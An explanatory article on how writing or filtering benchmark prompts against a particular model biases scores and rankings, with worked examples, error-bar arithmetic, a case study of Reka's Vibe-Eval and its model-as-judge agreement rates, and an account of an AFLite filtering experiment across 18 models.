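# Writing Hard Benchmarks Against One's Own Model: Selection Bias and the Scoring of Answers

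## How prompts are chosen to defeat a model, and what this does to the score

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts (questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring a model's responses. The models are mostly language models, programs that produce text in response to text and sometimes images. The builders of a benchmark usually write a reference answer, also called the answer key, for each prompt, and a model's score is the percentage of its responses that match. A few lines of code can check an answer that is a letter or a number. People can grade sentences and essays, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use an automatic judge, a second language model that grades the response given the prompt and usually the reference answer.

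Many benchmark builders also try each prompt on a particular model, often their own, and keep the prompts it gets wrong. They have a good reason for doing this, but it changes what the score means.

Benchmark writers look for prompts that defeat a model because existing benchmarks become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce. By that measure, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Small improvements are also harder to detect near the ceiling. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural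 Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) estimates that showing a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test questions as showing one from 80% to 81%. Writing harder prompts takes less work than collecting that many questions.

A benchmark can also be too hard to rank models. If every model fails every prompt, they all score 0%, which separates them no better than if they all scored 100%. A prompt helps to rank models only when some of them solve it and others do not. Akhtar and colleagues call it "stagnation" when the top models' scores cluster well below the maximum. Unlike a saturated test, a stagnant one may become useful once some model begins to solve it.

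### Writing against a model and filtering by one

There are two ways to use the target model, which is the model the prompts are meant to defeat. In adversarial writing, people check prompts against the target as they write and keep those it fails. An early example is *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), in which question writers saw a system's predictions as they worked and looked for edits that would make it fail but still let humans answer. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gave crowd workers a passage and asked them to write a question about it. The target answered immediately, and if its answer overlapped enough with the worker's own, the worker had to try again. The workers beat the weakest of three target models 59.4% of the time and the strongest 44.0%.

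In adversarial filtering, the builders run the target model on existing questions and discard the ones it gets right. Filtering can only select from those questions, whereas a writer who sees the target's answers can probe for its particular weaknesses. The prompts that remain after either procedure form a hard set.

A filtered set is drawn from an original pool of questions, while an adversarially written set often has no such pool. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) shows that one can sometimes recover a model's score on the pool from its score on the harder test, by measuring its accuracy at each level of difficulty and weighting each level by its share of the pool. This works only if the test questions at each level are a fair sample of the pool's questions at that level, which is harder to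 ensure when the questions were selected because one model failed them.

### What the selection does to the score

Suppose two equally able models, A and B, each solve 700 of 1,000 questions, and A's developer keeps only the 300 that A failed. A scores 0% on this hard set, however able it is, because any model that makes mistakes could face a test consisting entirely of them, as Bowman and Dahl point out. B's mistakes only partly overlap with A's, so B solves 120 of the 300, or 40%. If the developer had kept B's failures instead, A would have scored 40% and B 0%. This is selection bias, because the score depends on whose failures the developer collected as well as on what the models can do.

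A's score of zero on the hard set will also rise if A is run again, even if the model hasn't changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose A always solves 600 of the 1,000 questions, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time. On the collecting run, it fails about 300 questions: the 200 it never solves and about 100 of those it solves half the time. When A is run again on these 300, it will solve about 50 of that 100, for a score of about 17%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which means that results selected for being unusually low tend to be higher when measured again.

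Suppose A's developer trains a successor that is no better than A. It also solves 700 of the original 1,000, but because it comes from a new training run, its mistakes overlap with A's only about as much as B's do.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 300 that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A, on the run that selected the questions | 70% | 0% |
| A, run again | 70% | about 17% |
| A's successor, no better overall | 70% | 40% |
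| B | 70% | 40% |

A chart comparing the successor's 40% with A's 0% would show a large advance where there was none. The successor gained 120 questions inside the hard set but lost 120 among the 700 that the developer discarded, and the score leaves out those losses. Comparing the successor with A's rerun is fairer, but still shows 23 points of apparent progress. The developer could keep only questions that A fails eight times out of eight, a filter that a question A solves half the time would survive once in 256 tries. This would nearly eliminate A's gain on the rerun but would not reduce the successor's advantage.

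Real models behave much like this. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained their target models on the same data, changing only the random seed, the copies did not reliably fail the questions the originals had got wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect on other models. The task was to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the first round, people wrote examples to defeat a language model called BERT, which scored 0% on the resulting test. RoBERTa, a stronger model with the same training data, scored 47.6%. On MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill, the two were only about 4 points apart.

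In the second round, Nie and colleagues made a further-trained RoBERTa the target, and the two models' ranking reversed. RoBERTa scored 19.3% and the old BERT 28.9%, although RoBERTa still led by about 4 points on MNLI. Both scores are below the 33% that guessing would give, so the writers had evidently found weaknesses that the two models shared. But anyone who had seen only the second-round test would have picked the weaker model. Bowman and Dahl worry that this gives developers an incentive to build models that make different errors from the target's, even if they make no fewer.

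### Wrong answer keys among the failures

A question can also enter a hard set because its answer key is wrong. The target answers correctly, but its answer doesn't match the key, so the builders record a failure. If the builders again start with 1,000 questions, 3% of them have wrong keys, and the target solves 90% of the other 970, it fails 97 of those. It is also marked wrong on the 30 questions with wrong keys, assuming its answer never matches the wrong key. The hard set then has 127 questions, and 30 of them, or about 24%, have wrong keys.

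With a stronger target, which solves 98% of the sound questions, only about 19 real failures remain beside the same 30 faulty questions, so about 61% of the hard set is faulty. A stronger target therefore yields a smaller hard set with a larger share of faulty questions. It also lowers the score of a model that answers everything correctly, from 76% on the first set to 39% on the second.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, puts the relation into a formula:

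faulty share of the hard set = faulty share of the pool × fraction of faulty items kept ÷ fraction of all items kept

In the first example this is 3% × 1 ÷ 0.127, or 24%. Guo tested the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Two groups of researchers have relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so we can count the wrong labels that get through any filter. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Among the images that a single classifier fails, the share is 28%, and among those that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers fail, it is 61%. By the formula, only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images got past all 66 classifiers, so the assumption that every faulty item survives is too strong here. The share of wrong labels still rose because a much smaller fraction of the correctly labelled images got past all 66.

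The published figures suggest the same pattern in text. Nie and colleagues had other people check each apparent failure. About 38% of BERT's went unconfirmed in the first round, as did about half of the stronger RoBERTa's in the second. Some of these will be cases on which reasonable people differ, but those are no better as test questions. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 programming tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had defective tests or descriptions. The audit covered only the failures, so it does not show how many of the other 362 tasks are also defective.

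When a benchmark is near saturation, its faulty questions can outnumber a model's real errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on four well-known tests, two of them sets of school-level mathematics problems, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions was larger than the error rate reported for leading models.

A wrong "fail" verdict from a judge has the same effect as a wrong key. Suppose that the judge in the first example rejects 2% of correct answers. About 17 sound questions that the target solved now join the hard set, and the share of its 144 or so questions that are not real failures rises from 24% to 33%. With the 98% target it rises from 61% to 72%. If the judge errs at random, a second grading will reverse most of these verdicts, and the target's score will rise for that reason as well. (A lenient judge errs in the other direction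 and keeps real failures out of the set.)

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations, they attributed only 4 of 152 such cases to mistakes by the model. In one grading error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program awarded zero. Most of the grading errors came from programs like this one, which compare answers by fixed rules. On the benchmark that also used a language model as a judge, 18 of the 22 cases were faults in the questions or the reference answers, and only three were grading errors.

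A hard set can still have few wrong labels. ImageNet-A is a published set of photographs that defeated an earlier classifier, and Guo estimates that about 10% of its images have wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself. After the filtering, its builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects. A test can also stay hard after its labels are checked. Guo took the ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 on which both relabellings confirmed the original label and found no other object. The accuracy of models that had played no part in the selection rose from 22% to 44%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

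Another option is to avoid selecting on failure. *CoverBench* (2024), a test of checking claims against source material, does so expressly because the examples a model gets wrong are more likely to be mislabelled. It instead favours claims that models misjudged without seeing the source, and claims on which models disagreed with one another.

### The noise in a small test

Hard sets are often small, because good hard prompts take a lot of time or money to produce. In Nie and colleagues' work, the average time needed to obtain one confirmed failure rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, and those were short texts written by non-experts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label.

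A small test gives a rough score even if every key is right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts and asks how far the score would vary from one draw to another. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of prompts. At 40% correct on 100 prompts this is √(0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the model's underlying score could plausibly lie anywhere from 30% to 50%. Getting the standard error down to 1 point would take 2,400 prompts.

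Comparing two models is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. If both scores are near 40%, the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, so a lead must exceed roughly 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Miller recommends comparing the models prompt by prompt, since they answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 10 points, but close rivals differ by far less than that. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, the set that OpenAI audited, rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points.

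The formula is also somewhat optimistic on small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is about as easy to compute. At a score of 0%, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. No choice of interval corrects the target's score of zero on its own hard set, because all these methods assume that the prompts were drawn at random. The developer chose them by looking at the target's answers, which adds selection bias that the error bar doesn't include.

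Selection also distorts scores at the top of a table, where regression to the mean works in the opposite direction. The leader on any one test is probably both able and lucky. Two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. Even with 500 tasks, five times as many as in the example above, they could not tell the top 13 of the 173 systems apart.

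## Vibe-Eval: image questions written to defeat Reka Core

In 2024 Reka, an AI company, published Vibe-Eval, a benchmark of 269 questions about images. Reka's staff wrote 100 of them to defeat Reka Core, the company's most capable model at the time. Reka then tested Core alongside 12 other models and also used it as the automatic judge. Newer models have since overtaken Core, but its results still show how writing questions against a model can lower its ranking, and how little one can conclude about a judge from a high agreement rate.

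*Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024) aims to test models on the kind of open-ended questions that users ask. Reka pointed out in its announcement that MMMU, the standard test of image understanding at the time, was multiple choice. Public arenas, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous responses, use open-ended questions, but their operators have little control over how hard the prompts are, and the votes are noisy. Reka wanted a small set of prompts that it could control.

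### How Reka wrote the prompts

Staff on four continents wrote the prompts, each contributing about the same number. Each prompt consists of an image, a question or task about it, and a reference answer. For the 169 "normal" prompts, writers were asked for a question with an objectively correct answer that an expert could ideally work out within a minute. The reference answer had to include any reasoning steps so a grader could give partial credit. Most of the images were the writers' own photographs and screenshots, which no model could have seen in training.

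For the 100 hard prompts, the writers also had to make sure that Core's response was partly or wholly wrong. They had no list of topics to cover, because Reka wanted the mix of hard prompts to emerge from what was difficult for Core. One prompt shows a page from a climbing guidebook, with a diagram of a rock face and a list of its routes. The user asks for the name and grade of the route that reaches the highest point. The answer is number 60, "The Edge". Core, OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus all named other routes. Opus in effect answered a different question, giving the route that it claimed had the highest grade of difficulty.

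Every prompt then went through two rounds of independent review. Reka also tried to keep only prompts for which a grader could check responses against the reference answer without seeing the image, so that a text-only model could grade them.

Reka began writing questions to defeat Core because its first questions were too easy. Core and GPT-4V solved most of them, so the few that remained decided the ranking. To illustrate the problem, Padlewski and colleagues sketch a chart, without measured data, of how the scores of frontier models (the most capable of their time) vary with the difficulty of the benchmark. Scores are close to the ceiling on easy benchmarks, the "Oversaturated Zone", and close to zero on the hardest. Between the two is a "Goldilocks Zone", where a benchmark gives the most information because frontier models have some success but remain far below human performance.

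Vibe-Eval gives three reasons for choosing Reka's own model, Core, as the target. Core was among the best models at understanding images, and Reka controlled it fully, including which version was running. Reka also wanted to know about Core's failures more than any other model's, a reason the paper calls selfish. Finally, Reka could keep adding harder prompts as Core improved.

These are good reasons if the aim is to improve Core, because a developer looking for things to fix wants a list of failures, and the list doesn't have to be representative. It does have to be representative when the same prompts are used to rank Core against other companies' models. Reka adds that Core's failures only partly guided the writers, who also considered the failures of some other frontier models. The rivals' scores may therefore be somewhat low as well, by an unknown amount.

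Padlewski and colleagues also list four criteria for a good hard prompt: current frontier models can't solve it, it is interesting or useful to solve, it contains no errors, and an evaluator will find it unambiguous. The first criterion fits badly with their chart. If every prompt met it, every frontier model would score near zero, and the set would lie beyond the Goldilocks Zone. The actual hard set comes close to this. More than half of its prompts were too hard for every frontier model, so under strict right-or-wrong marking fewer than 50 would help rank those models.

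The last two criteria were the hardest to meet. A hard prompt often takes several steps of reasoning, and the person writing the reference answer can go wrong at any of them. Reviewers caught many errors, but the team found others only when it looked through the results. At least one error remains in the paper. A prompt shows a graph comparing three methods, "audiovisual", "visual" and "chance", and asks for a ranking. The reference answer ranks "visual" second but explains this by describing "the audio method". A person who can see the graph will probably work out what the writer meant, but a judge that has only the text may not.

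The judge misinterpreted some prompts that were clear to people. Reka found these by reading the judge's explanations of its ratings, and reworded the prompt or the reference answer. This was a sensible fix, but it fitted the benchmark to one judge, and another might misinterpret different prompts.

### Core's fall from third place to eighth

Padlewski and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives the automatic judge's scores for the nine that did best on the normal prompts.

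| Model | Normal prompts (%) | Hard prompts (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 64.9 | 46.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 64.8 | 53.0 | 11.8 |
| Reka Core | 62.8 | 38.2 | 24.6 |
| Reka Flash | 59.9 | 39.2 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 59.5 | 39.7 | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus | 59.2 | 41.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 56.4 | 38.5 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 53.7 | 39.9 | 13.8 |
| Reka Edge | 53.1 | 32.2 | 20.9 |

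Core ranked third on the normal prompts and eighth on the hard ones. It went from 3.6 points ahead of Opus to 3.6 points behind, and the smaller Reka Flash overtook it. Its drop of 24.6 points was the largest of all 13 models. Reka's two other models, Edge and Flash, had the next largest drops. We would expect this if models from the same company share some weaknesses, though Sonnet's drop was only about a point smaller than theirs.

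Human raters also ranked Core lower on the hard prompts. Reka converted their preferences into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. Core was third on the normal prompts, with 1168, and seventh on the hard ones, with 1009. This drop of 159 points was again the largest. Core went from 51 points ahead of Opus to 125 behind. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 57% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie on normal prompts and about 33% on hard ones. Flash fell by 83 points but Edge by only one, so the raters' preferences only partly support the idea that Reka's models share a weakness.

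(The paper contradicts itself on how the two leading models compare. According to its text, human raters preferred Gemini Pro 1.5 to GPT-4V on the hard prompts, but the table of ratings has GPT-4V ahead there and Gemini ahead on the normal ones. Exchanging the two models' ratings on both subsets would bring the table into line with the text and with the overall ratings, so the table probably has them the wrong way round. Core's fall is the largest either way.)

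Reka warns in a footnote that Core's score on the hard set is likely to be artificially low, and repeats the warning with a mark beside the 38.2% in the table. It calls the result an "anomaly" and attributes it to how the company collected the prompts.

The overall scores in the same table have no such mark, although hard prompts make up 37% of the set. Core leads Opus overall by 53.7% to 52.8%, but that order depended on how many hard prompts Reka wrote. Core's lead on the normal prompts equals its deficit on the hard ones, so the two models would have tied with equal numbers of each, and Opus would have led with a majority of hard prompts.

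### What 100 prompts can establish

Core ranked eighth on the hard prompts, but five models scored between 38.2% and 39.9%, and another 1.8 points would have put Core fourth.

Miller's standard error formula for answers scored right or wrong gives 4.9 points for a score of 38.2% on 100 prompts. Scores with partial credit vary less around the same average, so the formula gives an upper limit here. Core and Opus differed by 3.6 points on the hard prompts, and the standard error of that difference is at most about 7 points, or about 5 if the correlation between their results is 0.5.

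The swing between the two sets, from 3.6 points ahead to 3.6 behind, is 7.2 points. It is even less certain than the hard scores alone, because the normal scores have errors too. The limit on its standard error is nearly 9 points, or about 6 with the same correlation. A swing this large could easily arise by chance between two models that nobody had written prompts against.

The 95% intervals that Padlewski and colleagues calculated for each model's rank are also too wide to put Core, Opus, Flash and LLaVA in order on the hard prompts. Under the automatic judge, Core could rank anywhere from first to sixth on the normal prompts and from third to ninth on the hard ones, while Opus and Flash could rank anywhere from second to seventh on both. The hard prompts do separate Core from Gemini Pro 1.5, which led it by 14.8 points, and from Fuyu-8B, the weakest of the 13 models.

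The human ratings give Core narrower intervals, third to fifth on the normal prompts and fifth to ninth on the hard ones. Reka collected about 20,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, or roughly 74 for each prompt. More votes on a prompt reduce the noise in its grading, but because they add no new prompts, we can learn little from them about how Core would have done on another 100 prompts that the same people wrote in the same way.

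The case for selection bias therefore rests mainly on how Reka collected the prompts. The results give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. The five models from other companies that scored closest to Core on the normal prompts scored an average of 17.2 points lower on the hard prompts. Core dropped by about 7 points more. That difference is large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores, but 100 prompts are too few to measure it precisely.

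### Core as the judge

To grade a response, Core received the question, the response and the reference answer, but not the image. In early trials, adding the image had not brought its ratings closer to human preferences. Core rated each response from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct), with the numbers between for partial credit. Reka ran it three times on each response and averaged the ratings.

In three of the published examples, the judge gave partial credit to a response by Core. One photograph shows a pair of scissors on a tape measure, between the 113 and 130 cm marks, which makes them about 17 cm long. Core answered 20 cm and wrongly stated that the measurement started from zero. The judge gave this a 2. In another example, Core counted three yellow pillows instead of four but got the red and orange ones right, and the judge gave it a 3.

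The question in the third example is whether a path through a diagram of five points can use every line exactly once. In a connected diagram, this is possible if either none or two of the points have an odd number of lines. Core's response gave the rule correctly but miscounted the lines and wrongly concluded that no such path exists. Its counts for the five points added up to 11, but the total must be even because every line has two ends. The judge credited the correct statement of the rule and gave the response a 3.

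Ratings like these help explain how Core could score 38.2% on prompts it had already failed. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of prompts that Core solved. Some of the original failures were only partial, and even a perfect judge would have given them some credit. A lenient judge would raise the score further, as would any prompts that Core happened to get right when it ran again. The published scores don't show how much each of these contributed.

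Padlewski and colleagues found the judge more lenient than human raters, especially on the hard prompts. They also found that, as lenient judges tend to do, it gave strong and weak models similar scores, with 11 of the 13 models scoring between 32% and 46% on the hard prompts. They conclude that with so few prompts the benchmark is poorly suited to measuring small differences between models or small improvements to a single model.

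As the judge, Core showed little sign of favouring its own responses. Human raters also ranked it third on the normal prompts, and they ranked it one place higher than the judge did on the hard prompts.

### Raters, experts and the reference answer

The human raters worked for an outside company. They saw the prompt, the image, the reference answer and four anonymous responses, and answered questions about each response, such as how accurate it was. Reka inferred their preferences from these answers. When Reka had asked raters to rank the responses directly, they tended to choose arbitrarily between two that were equally good or bad. Rating each response separately made it easier to leave a tie.

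Many of the hard prompts needed specialist knowledge or a lot of time, so these raters relied heavily on the reference answer. That works when a response matches the reference exactly, but a rater has to understand the problem to decide how much credit a flawed response deserves. Reka reports that human ratings varied more on the hard prompts than on the normal ones and suspects that raters lacked the knowledge to give partial credit consistently.

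The raters and the judge both rely on the reference answer, so if it is wrong, both will mark down a correct response. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the reference answers are correct. This matters most in a hard set, where wrong reference answers tend to be more common.

Reka then tried better-qualified graders, a panel of its own technical staff, and passed difficult prompts to whoever knew the subject. The panel graded all the models very harshly. According to Padlewski and colleagues, most models got similar, nearly random results, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 and GPT-4V did clearly better.

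This seriously qualifies the hard scores. If strict and knowledgeable graders can hardly tell most of the models apart, much of the difference between Opus's 41.8% and Core's 38.2% may come from how one judge gave partial credit. By the terms of Reka's own chart, the hard set was in the Goldilocks Zone for the two leading models and too hard for the others. The panel was not independent, though, since Reka's staff had also written the prompts and the reference answers.

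### An agreement rate without the ties

The paper's evidence for the automatic judge is that it agreed with the human raters 94.2% of the time on the normal prompts and 97.2% on the hard ones. The judge and the raters agreed if they preferred the same response from a pair answering the same prompt. Padlewski and colleagues left out every pair that either side had scored as a tie, and they defined ties broadly. The judge's two ratings had to differ by at least 2 points on the 5-point scale to count as a preference, and the raters' weakest preferences also counted as ties.

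Most pairs were ties by this definition. On the normal prompts, 77.7% were ties according to the judge and 71.3% according to the raters. On the hard prompts, 80.9% were ties according to the judge and 76.7% according to the raters.

At these rates, out of 1,000 pairs of responses to hard prompts, the judge would prefer one response in 191 pairs and the raters would in 233. The 97.2% agreement rate covers only the pairs where both have a preference. There can be at most 191 of those, but there could be far fewer. There would be about 45 if the judge's ties were independent of the raters'. The table shows what the same agreement rate would mean in three cases.

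| Pairs on which both have a preference | Both prefer the same response | Both call a tie | Same verdict, counting ties (of 1,000) | Share of the raters' 233 preferences that the judge matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 | 186 | 767 | 953 | 80% |
| 100 | 97 | 676 | 773 | 42% |
| 45 | 44 | 621 | 665 | 19% |

The judge is a good substitute for the raters in the first case, but in the last it misses four-fifths of the differences they considered clear. All three cases give an agreement rate of about 97% and are compatible with the published tie rates.

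The 97.2% agreement rate is still well above the rate of about half that a judge choosing at random would reach on the decided pairs. When the judge and the raters both saw a large difference, they almost always preferred the same response. But the benchmark scores also depend on small differences. A response that gets a 3 where another gets a 2 raises its model's average, although the agreement rate treats the pair as a tie and leaves it out. Such differences may well have decided the order of the models in the middle of the hard-set table, which were less than 2 percentage points apart.

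The agreement rate is higher on the hard prompts than on the normal ones, yet Padlewski and colleagues conclude that the judge's correlation with human judgement is weaker on the hard prompts. Dropping ties may also explain how both can be true. When most models fail a prompt, most pairs of responses to it are ties, and the remaining pairs are likely to be easy to grade, such as a correct answer beside a hopeless one.

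Comparing whole rankings slightly supports their conclusion. The rank correlation between the judge's ordering of the 13 models and the human raters' ordering is about 0.98 on the normal prompts and 0.96 on the hard ones, where 1 means identical orders. These figures are high mainly because the models were so unequal that almost any grader would put GPT-4V above Fuyu-8B. The raters disagreed with the judge about the order of the five models it had scored between 38.2% and 39.9%. The judge put LLaVA at the top of this group and Flash in the middle, and the raters swapped the two.

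On the hard prompts, the judge also agreed with the expert panel on 99.8% of decided pairs, compared with 96.6% for the ordinary raters. A generous judge and a harsh panel can agree this closely because the rate measures only which of two responses each preferred. If a judge rated every response one point too high, the models' scores would rise, but its preferences and agreement rate would stay the same.

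### Later models and other judges

The first update to the leaderboard on the code page for Reka's *Vibe-Eval* added OpenAI's GPT-4o at the top, with 68.1% on the normal prompts and 54.1% on the hard ones, and left the original 13 scores unchanged. A later version of the leaderboard has newer models and different scores for some of the old ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went from 64.8% to 70.6% on the normal prompts and from 53.0% to 52.3% on the hard ones. A change of judge or a newer version of the model could explain this.

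That leaderboard also includes a newer Reka Flash, which shows the same pattern as Core. On the normal prompts it scored 65.8%, ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 63.8% and Mistral's Pixtral Large at 62.3%. On the hard prompts it scored 39.3%, behind GPT-4o-mini at 44.7% and Pixtral at 43.0%. Its hard score has the same warning mark as Core's. The differences are again too small to be conclusive on their own, but they suggest that a set written against one model can also disadvantage later models from the same developer.

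Reka had designed the hard set to separate the best models, and at first it seemed to. Gemini Pro 1.5 and GPT-4V were 0.1 points apart on the normal prompts and 7 points apart on the hard ones. On the later leaderboard, the top four models (Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were spread over 5.3 points on the normal prompts and only 1.7 on the hard ones, where three of them scored 52.3%. The prompts they still failed may have been too difficult for all four, or the reference answers may have been faulty.

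Google continued to use the benchmark, with its own model as the judge. Its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives one Vibe-Eval score per model, without separating normal and hard prompts. The scores range from 51.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 67.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They don't match Reka's scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash has 55.4% in Google's report and 67.1% overall on Reka's later leaderboard. Google and Reka may have tested different versions of the model, but a stricter judge at Google probably explains part of the gap, since Gemini 1.5 Pro also scores about 8 points lower in Google's report.

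In Google's report, which uses one judge for both models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 67.2%, 11.8 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash. That gap is larger than chance would explain on 269 prompts, though a Gemini model did the grading. Reka reports 67.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so comparing Google's score for the newer model with Reka's score for the older one would make the two look equal.

Smaller changes in score are much weaker evidence. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 69.4% for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 65.6% for the May version. By the same formula, the standard error of a score near 67% on 269 prompts is up to 2.9 points, so the 3.8-point drop isn't good evidence that the model got worse at understanding images. The model card has no Vibe-Eval scores for the rival models it lists. Google took rivals' results from their developers' reports, which apparently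 didn't include any.

Other work confirms that the choice of judge can change scores like these. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to use information from images and text, tried several judges on the same two sets of responses, and the average score varied noticeably by judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the highest scores, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family gave the lowest.

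Reka had planned to add harder prompts as models improved, because it expected the original ones to become saturated. LLM Stats' *Vibe-Eval* page, which collects published scores, still describes a set of 269 prompts. It lists only eight models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models from 2025 hold the top three places, with a high score of 67.2%. Google itself reported a higher score, 69.4%, in March 2025. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the lack of a newer record probably means that developers have stopped reporting Vibe-Eval scores.

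## An experiment that filtered the same tests with 18 different models

Reka wrote its hard prompts against a single model, so we can't know how Core would have ranked if the target had been Claude Opus or GPT-4V. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared targets by filtering four existing tests with 18 different models and running all 18 on every version. If the choice of target made no difference, the models would keep roughly the same order throughout.

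The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and other language models, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Such a model starts as a base model trained on a large amount of general text. Before it can do a particular task, researchers need to fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Two fine-tuned models can therefore share the same base model.

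Two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, use the inference task described earlier, in which a model judges whether one text follows from another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Phang and colleagues chose them partly because nobody had used a target model to build them.

### How AFLite finds the easy questions

The simplest filter would run the target once and discard what it got right, but this also keeps questions that the target failed by bad luck. Phang and colleagues used AFLite, an existing algorithm that doesn't look at the target's answers at all. It removes the questions that simple classifiers can reliably answer from the target's internal representation of the text. With the settings for MNLI, it works like this:

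1. Fine-tune the target on a tenth of the training examples. Run it on every example and record how it represents the text, as a long list of numbers.
2. Draw 50,000 training examples at random. Train a weak classifier on them, a simple model that sees only the lists of numbers and predicts the label. Use it to predict the labels of the other training examples.
3. Do this 64 times with new random draws. An example's predictability score is the share of the predictions about it that were correct.
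4. Remove the most predictable examples, up to 10,000 of them, as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop after a round that removes fewer than 10,000, or when the dataset has shrunk to a preset size.

The algorithm's developers ran it on a whole dataset before dividing the data into training and test examples. Phang and colleagues wanted to change only the test, so they never trained the classifiers on test examples. In each round, the same 64 classifiers also predicted the label of every remaining test example, and the researchers removed those that at least 48 classifiers got right. They set no limit on how many examples they could remove per round, and with most targets they removed more than half of the test in the first round.

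Phang and colleagues evaluated new copies of the models on the filtered tests. They fine-tuned each base model three times on the full training data, ran the filter three times, and averaged the results. A new copy played no part in the selection, so bad luck at that stage can't explain a low score. If it does unusually badly, the likely cause is a weakness it shares with other copies of the same base model.

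### Scores and rankings after filtering

Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. When the filter targeted the strongest of the 18, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples, where guessing would give 33%. On all four tests, stronger targets generally meant lower scores for every model. Scores on the two common-sense tests stayed well above chance, perhaps because these were harder for the models to begin with and the weak classifiers could remove less.

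The weakest models were a mild exception, doing slightly better on three of the tests as the target became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on shortcuts. Filtering with a weak target then keeps the questions on which the shortcuts fail, and other weak models do worse than chance on these. A stronger target answers some of them correctly, so the filter removes them.

The ranking of the models changed with the target. On MNLI and SNLI, strong targets greatly distorted the ranking. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to finish higher, though not in a consistent order. The scores before filtering may explain much of this difference. The seven best models on MNLI were within 1.7 points of one another, while the same seven were spread over 13 points on Cosmos QA, so reordering them there would take much larger changes in their scores.

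Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on a full test with its rank after filtering by its own base. Nearly all the models fell, typically by several places, except the weakest, which were already at the bottom. No model rose in any of the 72 comparisons (18 models on four tests).

### Chance and shared weaknesses

Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong filter leaves mostly questions that no model can answer, so the models are close to guessing and their ranking is close to random. On MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters. If their scores were evenly spaced, adjacent models would be 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score of 40% is about 1.5 points, so many adjacent models would swap places on another 1,000 questions of the same kind.

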